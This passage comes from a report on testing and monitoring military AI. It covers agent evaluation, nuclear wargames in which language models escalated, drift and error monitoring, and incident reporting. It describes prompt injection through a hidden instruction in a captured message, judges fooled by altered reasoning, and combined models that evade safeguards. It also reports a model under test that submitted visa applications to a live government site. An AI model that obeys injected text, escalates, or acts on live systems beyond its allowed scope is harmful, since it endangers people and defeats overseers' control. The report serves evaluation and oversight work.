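The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. A team of experts then examined it again before the flight test, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control as well as of parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the loops of commands and feedback that connect people, software and machine. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it should not, came too early, too late or out of order, or lasted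 too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

The team found 50 additional safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The network could command movements about several axes at once in ways that might become hazardous, and the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its limits was inadequate. Some procedures for handing control between the human and the network were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre intended to make that handover safe might not have done so.

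This is good evidence that the mandatory reviews had left important gaps. Several of the problems lay between components, where testing the network alone would not have found them. It is weaker evidence for the method's general value, because the analysis gives no probabilities, its quality depends on the experts, and no second team used another method on the same aircraft. The guidebook's summary also omits how many issues the earlier reviews had caught, so readers cannot calculate the share they missed. It does not name the aircraft or report how many flights took place or how they went.

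Results of operational tests are becoming harder to obtain. DOT&E must give Congress an unclassified annual report, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared in March 2026. That summer the Pentagon removed website links to DOT&E's annual reports and to lists of the programmes it oversees, saying this was to strengthen operational security. The files were still accessible on 17 August, and POGO, an American watchdog group, published its own links to them. By the end of August, the Pentagon had stopped publishing the reports altogether, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

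In June 2026, congressional auditors warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the office's ability to find problems first (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Britain has published its directive, but no results from trials under it appear to be public. Without the number of trials, the number of failures and the test conditions, outsiders cannot calculate even an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that has passed.

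## Testing language models and agents used in command

The American manual on operational testing does not cover generative AI, but military headquarters have begun to adopt it. In June 2026, the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, whose software agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether existing test methods can support such promises.

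### How an agent differs from a target classifier

An agent is a language model plus software that gives it memory and access to tools, such as databases and planning programs. The software runs a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action.

Testers can compare a target classifier's label with the ground truth, but they have no single right answer to compare with an agent's plan for defending a port. The agent can also give two staffs different plans for the same problem, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

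Memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its earlier work. Tools let it choose what to read, so it determines part of its own test input. They may also let it change records or send messages. In larger systems, one agent divides a task among several others and combines their answers. These agents often communicate in ordinary prose, which has no fixed format for testers to check.

### The case against relying on conventional tests

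Officials who field a system need a claim about what it will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Richard and colleagues contend that agents mainly weaken the argument. A test can follow every procedure and be reported accurately but still poorly predict how an agent will behave in service.

The researchers extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions behind each practice. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. The practices cover eight dimensions, shown here with examples for an agent that drafts plans.

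| Dimension | Example of what testers examine |
|---|---|
| Functional performance | Whether the plans achieve the objective |
| Non-functional performance | Speed, cost and use of computing power |
| Robustness | Plans drafted from incomplete or false reports |
| Behavioural stability | Differences between repeated runs |
| Differential performance | Differences between theatres or types of operation |
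| Security | Resistance to attacks on the model, tools and memory |
| Safety | Harmful actions outside the agreed limits |
| Human-machine teaming | Whether officers notice and correct bad plans |

Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions behind these practices and judge that agents weaken all of them. They sorted the assumptions into four groups: that testers can specify the task, that behaviour is stable, that tests of the parts predict how the whole system behaves, and that people can supervise the system.

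This judgement is based on reasoning from documents, not on tests of an agent, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The argument is most convincing where it follows directly from an agent's design. For example, an agent that remembers earlier work is no longer quite the same as the one testers examined, though only trials can establish how much worse it performs as a result.

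### Specifying the task

To limit the number of tests, testers sort inputs into classes and try a few from each. This works only if inputs in the same class lead to similar behaviour. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reassigns units across a theatre. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could reasonably put both proposals in the class "reassignments" and examine only the harmless one.

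Testers also cannot list all the inputs beforehand, because the agent selects sources as it works. A document it retrieves may contain text that the model follows as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Checking the document's format will not expose the attack. The agent can also gain new tools and start working with other agents after approval, for instance when an ally's system joins a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement.

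One proposal is to make narrower claims about the agent. Officials would approve it for one role under stated conditions, much as engineers define where a driverless car may operate. The comparison is limited because road types and weather are easier to list than an enemy's choices.

Testers would also score the steps an agent takes to reach an answer, including its sources and tool calls. A second language model can do some of this scoring, but it must also be tested. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to exploration than to certification.

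A simple monitoring program, like those that override unsafe decisions on vehicles, could block any order that moves a unit without authorisation, but it could not determine whether an order serves the commander's intent.

### Keeping behaviour stable

An agent's trials may not be independent, because anything stored in its memory during one trial can affect the next. Within a trial, a small difference at an early step can change every later step.

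Conventional practice also treats test evidence as valid until someone declares a change to the system. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps track of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the officer taking over cannot tell them apart. Its behaviour may change as the inferences accumulate, but the software version stays the same, so nothing triggers a new test.

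An agent may change its priorities because it is responding correctly to new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the resulting orders can look identical.

One proposal for measuring normal variation is to run the agent repeatedly on the same task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. Testers can then recognise a later change that exceeds this variation. To find its cause, they can replay recorded runs or alter one item of memory at a time. Under the same proposal, testers would also have to show that a correction reaches every summary and plan that relied on the mistaken item. To detect gradual change in service, they can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it and the deployed agent the same sample of live inputs.

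A simpler remedy is to erase the agent's memory before each task. This would remove much of the problem for an agent that drafts occasional plans, but an agent that has to track a situation from one watch to the next needs that memory.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

Suppose one agent plans supplies for an operation, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan is sound on its own, but one assumes that the attack starts at dawn and another assumes noon. Testing the agents separately will not reveal the conflict, because it appears only when a coordinating agent combines the plans. Human staffs would often have caught it while talking to each other.

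Models that are safe individually can also be unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that showed this, though not in a command system. An attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time using either model alone.

The proposed tests therefore assess the assembled system as a whole for approval. Testers vary how the agents divide the work, insert known errors where one agent hands over to another, and trace how far the errors spread. Adding or replacing an agent reopens the approval, as would a supplier's change of model. These tests need many runs because differences between designs can be small. For seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

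### Supervising the agent

A supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, the authority to stop it, and enough time to do so. Agents make all three harder to maintain. Their behaviour changes as they accumulate memory, and when they delegate to each other, an error can enter the commander's picture of the situation before anyone has looked at it. The number of recommendations an officer must check depends on how fast the software produces them rather than on the size of the staff.

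Richard and colleagues propose no assurance claims for supervision. They explain that this would take experiments with human operators and a reliable measure of the agent's normal performance, since judging whether an officer trusts an agent too much requires knowing how often the agent is right. They do suggest recording when and why officers reject the agent's recommendations, but testers would still have to plant errors to detect overreliance. A programme could therefore meet all ten of the framework's claims and still have no evidence that human oversight works.

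### A worked example: drafting a course of action

Suppose that, in a test, a headquarters gives an agent 40 intelligence reports and asks for a plan to retake a bridge. The testers wrote the reports, so they know where the enemy is. They included an outdated sighting, two reports that contradict each other, and a captured message with a hidden instruction for the agent.

| Step | What testers check |
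|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | The agent has the right objective and limits |
| 2. Select reports | It includes every important report |
| 3. Extract positions and times | They match the reports |
| 4. Remove outdated information | The old sighting plays no part in the plan |
| 5. Resolve contradictions | The agent weighs the evidence or flags the conflict |
| 6. Look up friendly units | It queries the right database |
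| 7. Draft options | Units can arrive in time with enough fuel |
| 8. Check permissions | Every action has the necessary authority |
| 9. Compare options | The stated risks fit the evidence |
| 10. Write the plan | Each factual statement has a source |

Experienced planners then grade the finished plan without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it. Several plans may be acceptable, so the graders need agreed criteria rather than a model answer. Testers report the share of runs with an acceptable plan, the share with all ten steps correct, and the share with a forbidden action, such as obeying the hidden instruction. They need all three figures because an agent that relies on the outdated sighting may still write a good plan if the enemy has not moved, but the same mistake could ruin the next plan.

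If an agent completes each step correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of completing ten steps without error is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and its chance of completing 50 is about 36%. To complete ten steps without error 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% at each step.

If a task has ten steps, each with a 98% success rate, and errors are independent, about 82% of runs will be free of errors. Errors are seldom independent, however, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. The share of error-free runs could be anywhere from 80%, if no run contains more than one error, to 98%, if the same runs contain all the errors. The 82% still holds if testers measure each step's success rate only in runs where every earlier step succeeded. An agent may also notice and repair a mistake, in which case the share of acceptable plans can exceed the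 share of flawless runs.

Richard and colleagues do not specify a number of repetitions. With 100 independent runs, testers could estimate a success rate of 82% to within about eight percentage points at 95% confidence. If the 100 runs were instead split into five on each of 20 scenarios, and the scenario alone decided whether the agent succeeded, the runs would provide only 20 independent results and the margin would grow to about 17 points. Testing more scenarios therefore improves the estimate of average performance.

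Repeating a scenario more times helps to find rare behaviour. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction in one run out of ten, five runs will miss it 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, by the formula for rare failures.

### Experiments in military planning

The US Air Force has published some results from its DASH exercises, which compare crews using AI tools with crews working without them. In DASH-2, the 2025 exercise in matching weapons to targets, seven teams had two weeks to build their tools. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance", according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

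A general on the team that ran the exercise was more cautious. He told The War Zone that an algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the algorithm's options were not viable. In one tool, 70% of recommendations were valid. If that rate applied to 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 50 hours to check them all.

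Later that year, DASH-3 covered complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft to new bases. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that people working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the options from the best tool were viable.

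This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that "at least one" algorithm made fewer errors than people, which is little evidence about the others. Henley does not give the number of options. If the 97% came from 32 successes in 33 attempts, the true rate could be as low as 84%, still far above 48%. A more serious limitation is that the simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand. Weather was one of the details the tools had got wrong in DASH-2. Organisers observed no hallucinations (false statements that a model invents), but some of the tools may not have been language models.

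There is less evidence on agents. Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme involving the company Scale AI, is meant to help draft plans and run simulated wargames of the alternatives, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Teams using it completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with equal or better output, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). That figure appeared in promotion for a Scale AI publication, without naming the testing organisation, so it is best treated as a vendor's claim.

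An experiment reported in Small Wars Journal set a staff of 14 students against two students who had built AI agents. Each side had only one team, so nobody can separate the effect of the agents from the effects of the students' skill or team size.

### Wargames and nuclear crises

Wargames test how language models make decisions under pressure. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five models all tended to escalate simulated conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with 12 newer models in 2025, and that stronger reasoning did not remove the risk.

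Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from a list of 30 actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

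GPT-5.2 crossed that level in one of six games without a deadline (17%) and in all eight games with one. The contrast is large but rests on few games, and Payne acknowledges that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to it.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found a different result. Their models avoided war in a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may contribute more to escalation than the model's disposition does, but they ran each version only a few times and could not establish this. Their game also, unlike Payne's, let players write their own moves.

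Whether a model answers can depend on how a test is worded, so a refusal in one format does not predict a refusal in another. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a collaboration between CSIS and Scale AI. They turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 multiple-choice prompts and gave each to eight models five times, shuffling the options every time. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts on average. For 24% of prompts, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

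The models chose one of the nuclear options in 8% to 23% of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. The average rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since the two countries have different nuclear policies. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not show that a model is restrained. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison and does not define correct answers.

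Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models. These probably make fewer planning errors, so the DASH results may understate what current tools can do. There is no similar reason to expect the newer versions to be more or less likely to escalate, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested.

Results from one test may not carry over to another, even for the same model. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the benchmark but reached nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games. The gap exists partly because a game gives the model many chances to escalate. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up, which included a hostile opponent, a history of earlier moves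 and, in some games, a deadline.

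## Monitoring performance in service

When a unit starts to use an AI-enabled system, the test results become a baseline. Monitoring means recording what the system does in the field, comparing the record with the baseline, and alerting someone if the two diverge. Operators cannot do this by eye because they see outputs one at a time. They may notice an absurd output, but they will hardly notice that errors have risen from one in twenty to one in ten.

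### From the log to the alert

For each output, the software should log the confidence score, the time, the place, the sensor, the model version and what the operator did next. It should also keep the input, which takes up far more space than this summary. Video at five megabits per second fills about 54 gigabytes a day, while one-kilobyte summaries of 5,000 detections fill five megabytes. A small drone might therefore keep every summary but full images for only a random sample of outputs. Analysts need some images because they cannot establish the ground truth from a summary. An agent's log also has to include its tool calls, its sources and every change to its memory, or nobody will be able to trace an error to its cause.

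Monitoring software then compares the log with the baseline. It should track recall and the share of non-targets that the model flags, as well as the share of alarms that are correct. When targets become rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct even if the model's error rates stay the same, as with the detector whose share of correct alarms fell from 84% to 32% in a quieter sector. Operators should then trust the alarms less, but developers don't need to repair the model. A monitor that tracks only the share of correct alarms cannot distinguish this case from a model that has got worse.

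Who should receive an alert depends on the problem. If the camera shows terrain unlike any in the tests, the operator needs a warning within seconds. A slow rise in errors matters most to the office that owns the model, while signs of tampering matter most to the cybersecurity team. The commander needs to know about anything that changes what the unit can rely on. Recipients should know beforehand what they may do, such as order more human checks, restrict the system's use, return to an earlier version or switch the system off.

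### Five things to monitor

| Type of monitoring | What the software records | Baseline | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness, terrain, sensor angle | The test data | Rockets carried in ordinary lorries |
| Outputs | Share of objects flagged, confidence scores | The same figures in testing | Missed targets |
| Results | Outputs checked against ground truth | Error rates in testing | Errors in unchecked outputs |
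| Security | Queries, logins, changes to files | Normal use and approved files | Decoys in front of the camera |
| Operators | Acceptances, rejections, time per decision | The operational test | Whether quick acceptance is justified |

Only monitoring of results measures errors directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of published methods, explains that error-rate monitors need the ground truth. Monitors that compare data distributions work without it, but they may react to changes that do not reduce performance.

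Output monitoring requires few resources but can miss serious failures. In that quieter sector, where 1% of objects are targets, the detector flags 2.9% of the objects it examines. If snow halves its recall, the detector will miss more than half the targets, but the share of objects it flags will fall only to 2.5%, because most of its alarms were already false.

Analysts cannot detect this failure by checking the alarms either, because a missed target raises no alarm. They have to examine some of the objects the model did not flag. In that sector, with recall still at 95%, they would have to examine about 1,900 unflagged objects, on average, to find one missed target.

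If operators' decisions, which the software already records, are used as a substitute for ground truth, the model will appear to improve as its operators grow careless. Suppose operators in the same sector accept every correct alarm and reject 90% of the false ones. A monitor that counts every accepted alarm as correct would put the share of correct alarms at 39%, when the true share is 32%. If the operators later reject only half of the false alarms, the monitor's figure rises to 66%, though the model has not changed.

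Monitoring how well operators judge the system's outputs requires some outputs whose right answers are known. Testers can plant errors in an exercise, but doing so in a live targeting queue is riskier, because the software has to withdraw each planted target before anyone acts on it, and a failed network link could leave one in place. Training runs on recorded data between missions are safer, although operators may be more careful when they know that only their score is at stake.

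### Measuring drift in the inputs

To measure input drift, engineers sort inputs into categories and compare how common each category was in testing with how common it is in the field. One widely used measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p*ᵢ is the share of test inputs in category *i*, *q*ᵢ is the share of field inputs and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

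The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common. Suppose 5% of the test images showed snow. If 40% of field images do, the divergence is 0.14. If 10% do, it is only 0.007, although snow is twice as common as it was in the test images. For a continuous quantity such as brightness, engineers divide the range into bands and use the same formula.

The measure gives the size of a change but not its effect on performance. A new camera with brighter images could produce a high value without causing extra errors, while the value stays at zero if an enemy hides rockets in ordinary lorries. The value also depends on the categories used, because a monitor that sorts images only by brightness may not distinguish snow from sand.

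Monitoring many quantities at once also causes false alarms. If a monitor tracks 22 independent quantities and each has a 1% chance of randomly crossing its limit at any given check, each check has about a 20% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

A simulated trial in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how badly such alarms can perform. The model made predictions about mental health from 22 inputs, and the researchers changed the data step by step until its performance declined. An alarm based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a limit of 0.1, went off sporadically even before the change began, and its alerts bore no relation to the size of the drift. A statistical test on the three most influential inputs found no shift. A third method, which looked for inputs that no longer fitted the main patterns in the original data, never raised an alert. The trial shows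 that a programme should test its drift alarms on data known to harm the model before relying on them, though one simulation with survey-style data cannot establish how often such failures would happen with drone images.

### Counting errors

If analysts can determine whether some outputs were correct, they can monitor errors with a cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running score. Suppose the model's error rate was 5% in testing and its owner fears a rise to 10%. An error is twice as likely at a 10% error rate as at 5%, so each error adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, to the score. A correct output is slightly less likely (90% instead of 95%), so each correct output subtracts 0.054. The score never goes below zero, which prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later decline. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, in this case 7.

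At an error rate of 5%, the score tends to fall and stays near zero. At 10%, it rises by about 0.021 per checked case on average, so it reaches 7 after about 340 cases.

With a threshold of 7, the average interval between false alarms is guaranteed to be at least e⁷, or about 1,100 checked cases. For these error rates, the usual approximation gives an average above 80,000, so the owner can use a lower threshold. A threshold of 5 would cut the delay to about 240 checked cases and still leave an average of more than 10,000 between false alarms.

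Checking takes most of the time. If analysts can check only one output in twenty, the model will have produced about 6,800 outputs by the time they have checked 340. About 680 of those outputs will be errors, twice the normal number. A headquarters that processes 5,000 outputs a day would reach this point in a day and a half, provided its analysts can check 250 a day. A small unit with 50 outputs a day would need four and a half months.

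A cumulative-sum test detects larger declines much sooner. Bloomberg's figures for Maven imply that the share of tanks it failed to recognise rose from about 40% to 70% in snow. A test tuned to that change would need only about 38 tanks to detect it, as long as analysts also found the tanks Maven missed.

The calculation assumes that the owner knows the normal error rate. If a model made five errors on 100 test images, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. That range includes both the normal rate and the higher rate that the owner wants to detect. A small test before deployment therefore weakens later monitoring, because nobody can tell whether an error rate of 9% in service means performance has declined.

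The method also assumes that errors are independent. A single patch of glare that spoils eleven frames in a row would push the score past 7, so analysts should check only one frame from each pass over a target.

### What war does to the evidence

A military analyst may have to wait for data from another sensor, a captured vehicle or a photograph of the wreckage to learn whether a model identified an object correctly, whereas an online shop soon learns whether a customer bought what its model recommended. The analyst will usually get this evidence only for objects that someone had a reason to look at again. Strikes provide feedback on alarms that crews believed, but little on alarms they rejected and even less on targets the model missed.

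The same mental-health simulation tested the effect of waiting for ground truth. Its error monitor raised an alarm when precision dropped by more than 5% from the baseline. When the researchers supplied the right answers at once, the alarm went off soon after performance began to decline. They then tried delays of a week, a month and a year. With delays of months to years, which *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* treats as realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended. A headquarters that issues 5,000 outputs a day and waits a month for ground truth would issue 150,000 before it could check the first one.

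Missing logs can distort the measured error rate as well as delay its calculation. Suppose a force flies 100 aircraft on one mission each, and the model fails badly on 13 of them. Eight of those 13 never return, and two other aircraft are lost for unrelated reasons. The 90 surviving logs contain five failures, which gives a failure rate of 5.6% instead of 13%. Sending logs by radio during the mission would help, but jamming may block the signal on the missions that most need explaining, and transmissions can reveal the aircraft's position.

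An enemy can also use logs to learn where sensors were looking and, once analysts have added the correct answers, which targets the model tends to miss. Encryption and short retention periods reduce the harm from a captured log, but strict limits on access can also keep the log from a contractor who could use it to diagnose a fault.

Enemies can attack the monitoring itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) warns of attackers who flood a system with chaff (misleading data intended to influence its outputs). It also describes queries and other inputs designed to make monitoring more expensive. If analysts can check 250 outputs a day, an enemy who fills the area with decoys can use up much of that capacity.

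Flooding the model with easy objects can also hide a decline. In the cumulative-sum test, 13 correct outputs cancel one error. Suppose a model's error rate has doubled to 10% because it fails on the enemy's newest launcher. If the enemy parks enough old lorries in view to add 38 easy objects for every 100 real cases, the overall error rate drops to about 7.2%. At that rate the score no longer tends to rise, so an alarm could take a very long time. Keeping a separate score for each type of object prevents this, but each score then needs about 340 checked cases of its own.

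### Monitoring with little or no ground truth

Researchers have proposed ways to detect a decline in performance without waiting for the correct answers. In one method, D3M, engineers produce several versions of a model that all fit the original data well, then measure how often the versions disagree about new data. More disagreement than usual suggests that the model has entered unfamiliar conditions. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), the method worked on several image and healthcare datasets and raised few false alarms over harmless changes. It needs no training data during monitoring, which would suit a drone that might be captured.

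But D3M's detection rate varied noticeably between runs, so engineers have to tune it more carefully, and its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. It can also miss disguised weapons, because versions of a model trained on the same images would all misclassify a lorry carrying hidden rockets as an ordinary lorry.

Other methods estimate errors from the model's own confidence. They work only if the confidence is realistic, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The US Air Force's missile detector was overconfident, so a monitor that relied on its scores would have shown no problem.

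*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) offers a compromise that combines a few true answers with many guesses by software. Suppose the software guesses the right answers for 2,000 outputs, and those guesses imply that the model's error rate is 6%. Analysts then check 100 of the outputs and find 11 errors, where the guesses implied seven. The guesses understated the error rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%. The method updates such estimates as new data arrive and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

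This is the most promising of these methods for military use because the guesses need not be right. But it saves little work if they are poor, and the checked outputs must be a fair sample. If analysts can check only vehicles that crews chose to strike, the correction will apply to those vehicles and may be wrong for the rest. A small random sample would be more useful than a larger set of cases chosen because they are easy to check.

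A unit can also create ground truth by driving its own vehicles through the sensor's view at recorded times. This is a good test of how the system performs with that camera, weather and terrain. It is a much weaker test of how the system performs on enemy vehicles, and it does not test performance against the enemy's methods of concealment.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's 2025 cybersecurity guide is advisory, but it restates several binding instructions that require AI systems to have a cybersecurity monitoring strategy. Once a system is in use, the responsible cybersecurity team must scan it for vulnerabilities and review its security controls at least once a year. An authorising official may accept the risk of leaving a system unmonitored, but must document and justify the decision in a plan of action and a formal exception to policy. DoD also recommends scanning for vulnerabilities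 whenever a programme adds a new model, and defining the conditions for retraining before the system enters service.

The annual minimum applies to security controls such as passwords, encryption and access rights. These controls can all work as intended while a detector loses half its recall in one snowfall. The guide calls the ability to monitor performance of the utmost importance, but it sets no performance threshold or checking frequency. It concludes that these "will likely need to be established" by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and the systems' owners. A programme could therefore satisfy the guide whether its monitoring plan would take a day or a year to detect a doubling of the error rate.

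Responsibility for performance is also unclear. Under the guide, authorising officials, who formally accept a system's security risk, are not responsible for the model's performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions. Each programme has to name someone else to act when errors rise. The guide's monitoring priorities include trend analysis for the infrastructure that hosts a model but not for the model itself. The guide does not apply retroactively, but owners of systems already in operation should use it in annual reviews and, where feasible, when updating them.

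For thresholds and frequencies, the guide refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon first published in November 2023 and hosts on its Tradewind AI website. The Toolkit is a set of checklists and assessments that each project can adapt. It draws on civilian standards and on earlier guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its publishers describe it as a "Minimum Viable Product", a basic version that they intend to improve.

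The Toolkit covers more kinds of change than the cybersecurity guide does. Under its monitoring step, a team should:

- keep testing whether the system meets its performance goals
- check that the task definition and data inputs remain valid
- look for drift, changes in how units use the system, and novel uses
- watch for operators who lose skills, make errors or misuse the system
- repeat assessments of risk and harm on a regular schedule
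- prepare to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways

Project teams should also plan to update their assessments when they add functions or data, or when the technology or political situation changes. Substantial changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new senior review.

The Toolkit's monitoring step contains no figures either, so teams that the guide refers there will find a list of procedures to establish but must still choose the numbers. Some flexibility is sensible, because an error rate tolerable in a tool for sorting photographs may be unacceptable in one that selects targets. But the Pentagon could require each programme to state its normal error rate, the rise it needs to detect and the longest acceptable delay in detecting it. Those figures largely determine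 how many outputs analysts have to check.

CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a page of advice for military organisations written as questions, asks whether they have tools for continuous monitoring and clear indicators for retiring a system. An organisation can answer yes to both without committing to a particular standard.

At a conference in San Diego in 2026, Gaurang Dave, chief technology officer of Marine Corps Systems Command, described authorisation as an ongoing process, according to MeriTalk (2026). He added that many AI products arrive as a black box, which makes them harder to monitor. Tomer Atzili, who leads work on frontier AI in the Navy's information office, called for continuous testing for drift, poisoned data and misalignment. Another Marine Corps official said his team still treated AI like ordinary software during security certification, despite concern that someone could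 manipulate a model after deployment.

These remarks show what officials want but not how many systems they monitor. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that congressional auditors have also looked at the Pentagon's capacity for oversight, and that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

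### Reporting incidents

When monitoring reveals a fault, other units that use the same model need to know. The Toolkit instructs teams to record near misses in an incident repository so that other projects can learn from them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that the repository was still in development when the Toolkit appeared. Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon also planned a separate incident database. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (May 2026) that no federal programme comprehensively tracked AI incidents.

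Several later proposals focus on the companies that supply the models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in October 2026. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

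That same month, the White House told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. A White House task force then put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report such incidents.

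A supplier can report a stolen model or an alarming test result, but it may never learn that its detector is missing tanks in a particular valley, so the unit using the detector has to report that. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Gillibrand introduced in June, would address part of this problem. Before approving AI for uses such as lethal targeting, officials would have to ensure that it had logs detailed enough for investigators and a mechanism for continuous monitoring after deployment.

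The broadest proposal for incident reports is a May 2026 draft section of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the annual defence policy bill. It would create one reporting programme for the whole department. Reportable incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a material loss of performance in realistic conditions, and near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Vulnerabilities would also be reportable, even if unexploited.

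A designated official would sort the reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For department-wide problems, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued. The programme would also need a way to obtain logs and model information quickly.

The draft would protect service members, civilian employees and contractors from retaliation for good-faith reports. Wiley Rein notes that this protection covers action taken "on the basis of that report alone", which may not reassure a contractor whose report reveals a breach of contract. The firm also expects that broad reporting duties could make companies more reluctant to share unfinished models. *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides for a government workshop, suggests an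 anonymous channel so that engineers can describe failures without fear of repercussions. Investigators might receive more reports this way but would find them harder to follow up.

The House draft does not define a material loss of performance, and the Pentagon's guide sets no threshold that could serve as a definition. If one programme sets its limit at a 10% error rate and another at 20%, a 15% error rate in the same detector would count as an incident in the first programme and as normal operation in the second.

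## Updating a fielded system and testing it again

The owner of a fielded system may update it because errors have risen, the enemy has brought a new launcher into service, someone has found a security hole, or the supplier has released a better model. Every update introduces software that testers have not examined, so the owner has to work out which of the old test results still hold, usually while units go on using the old version.

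### One update, from trigger to release

Suppose monitoring shows that a detector is missing tanks in snow. The update could run like this:

| Stage | What the team does | What would stop the update |
|---|---|---|
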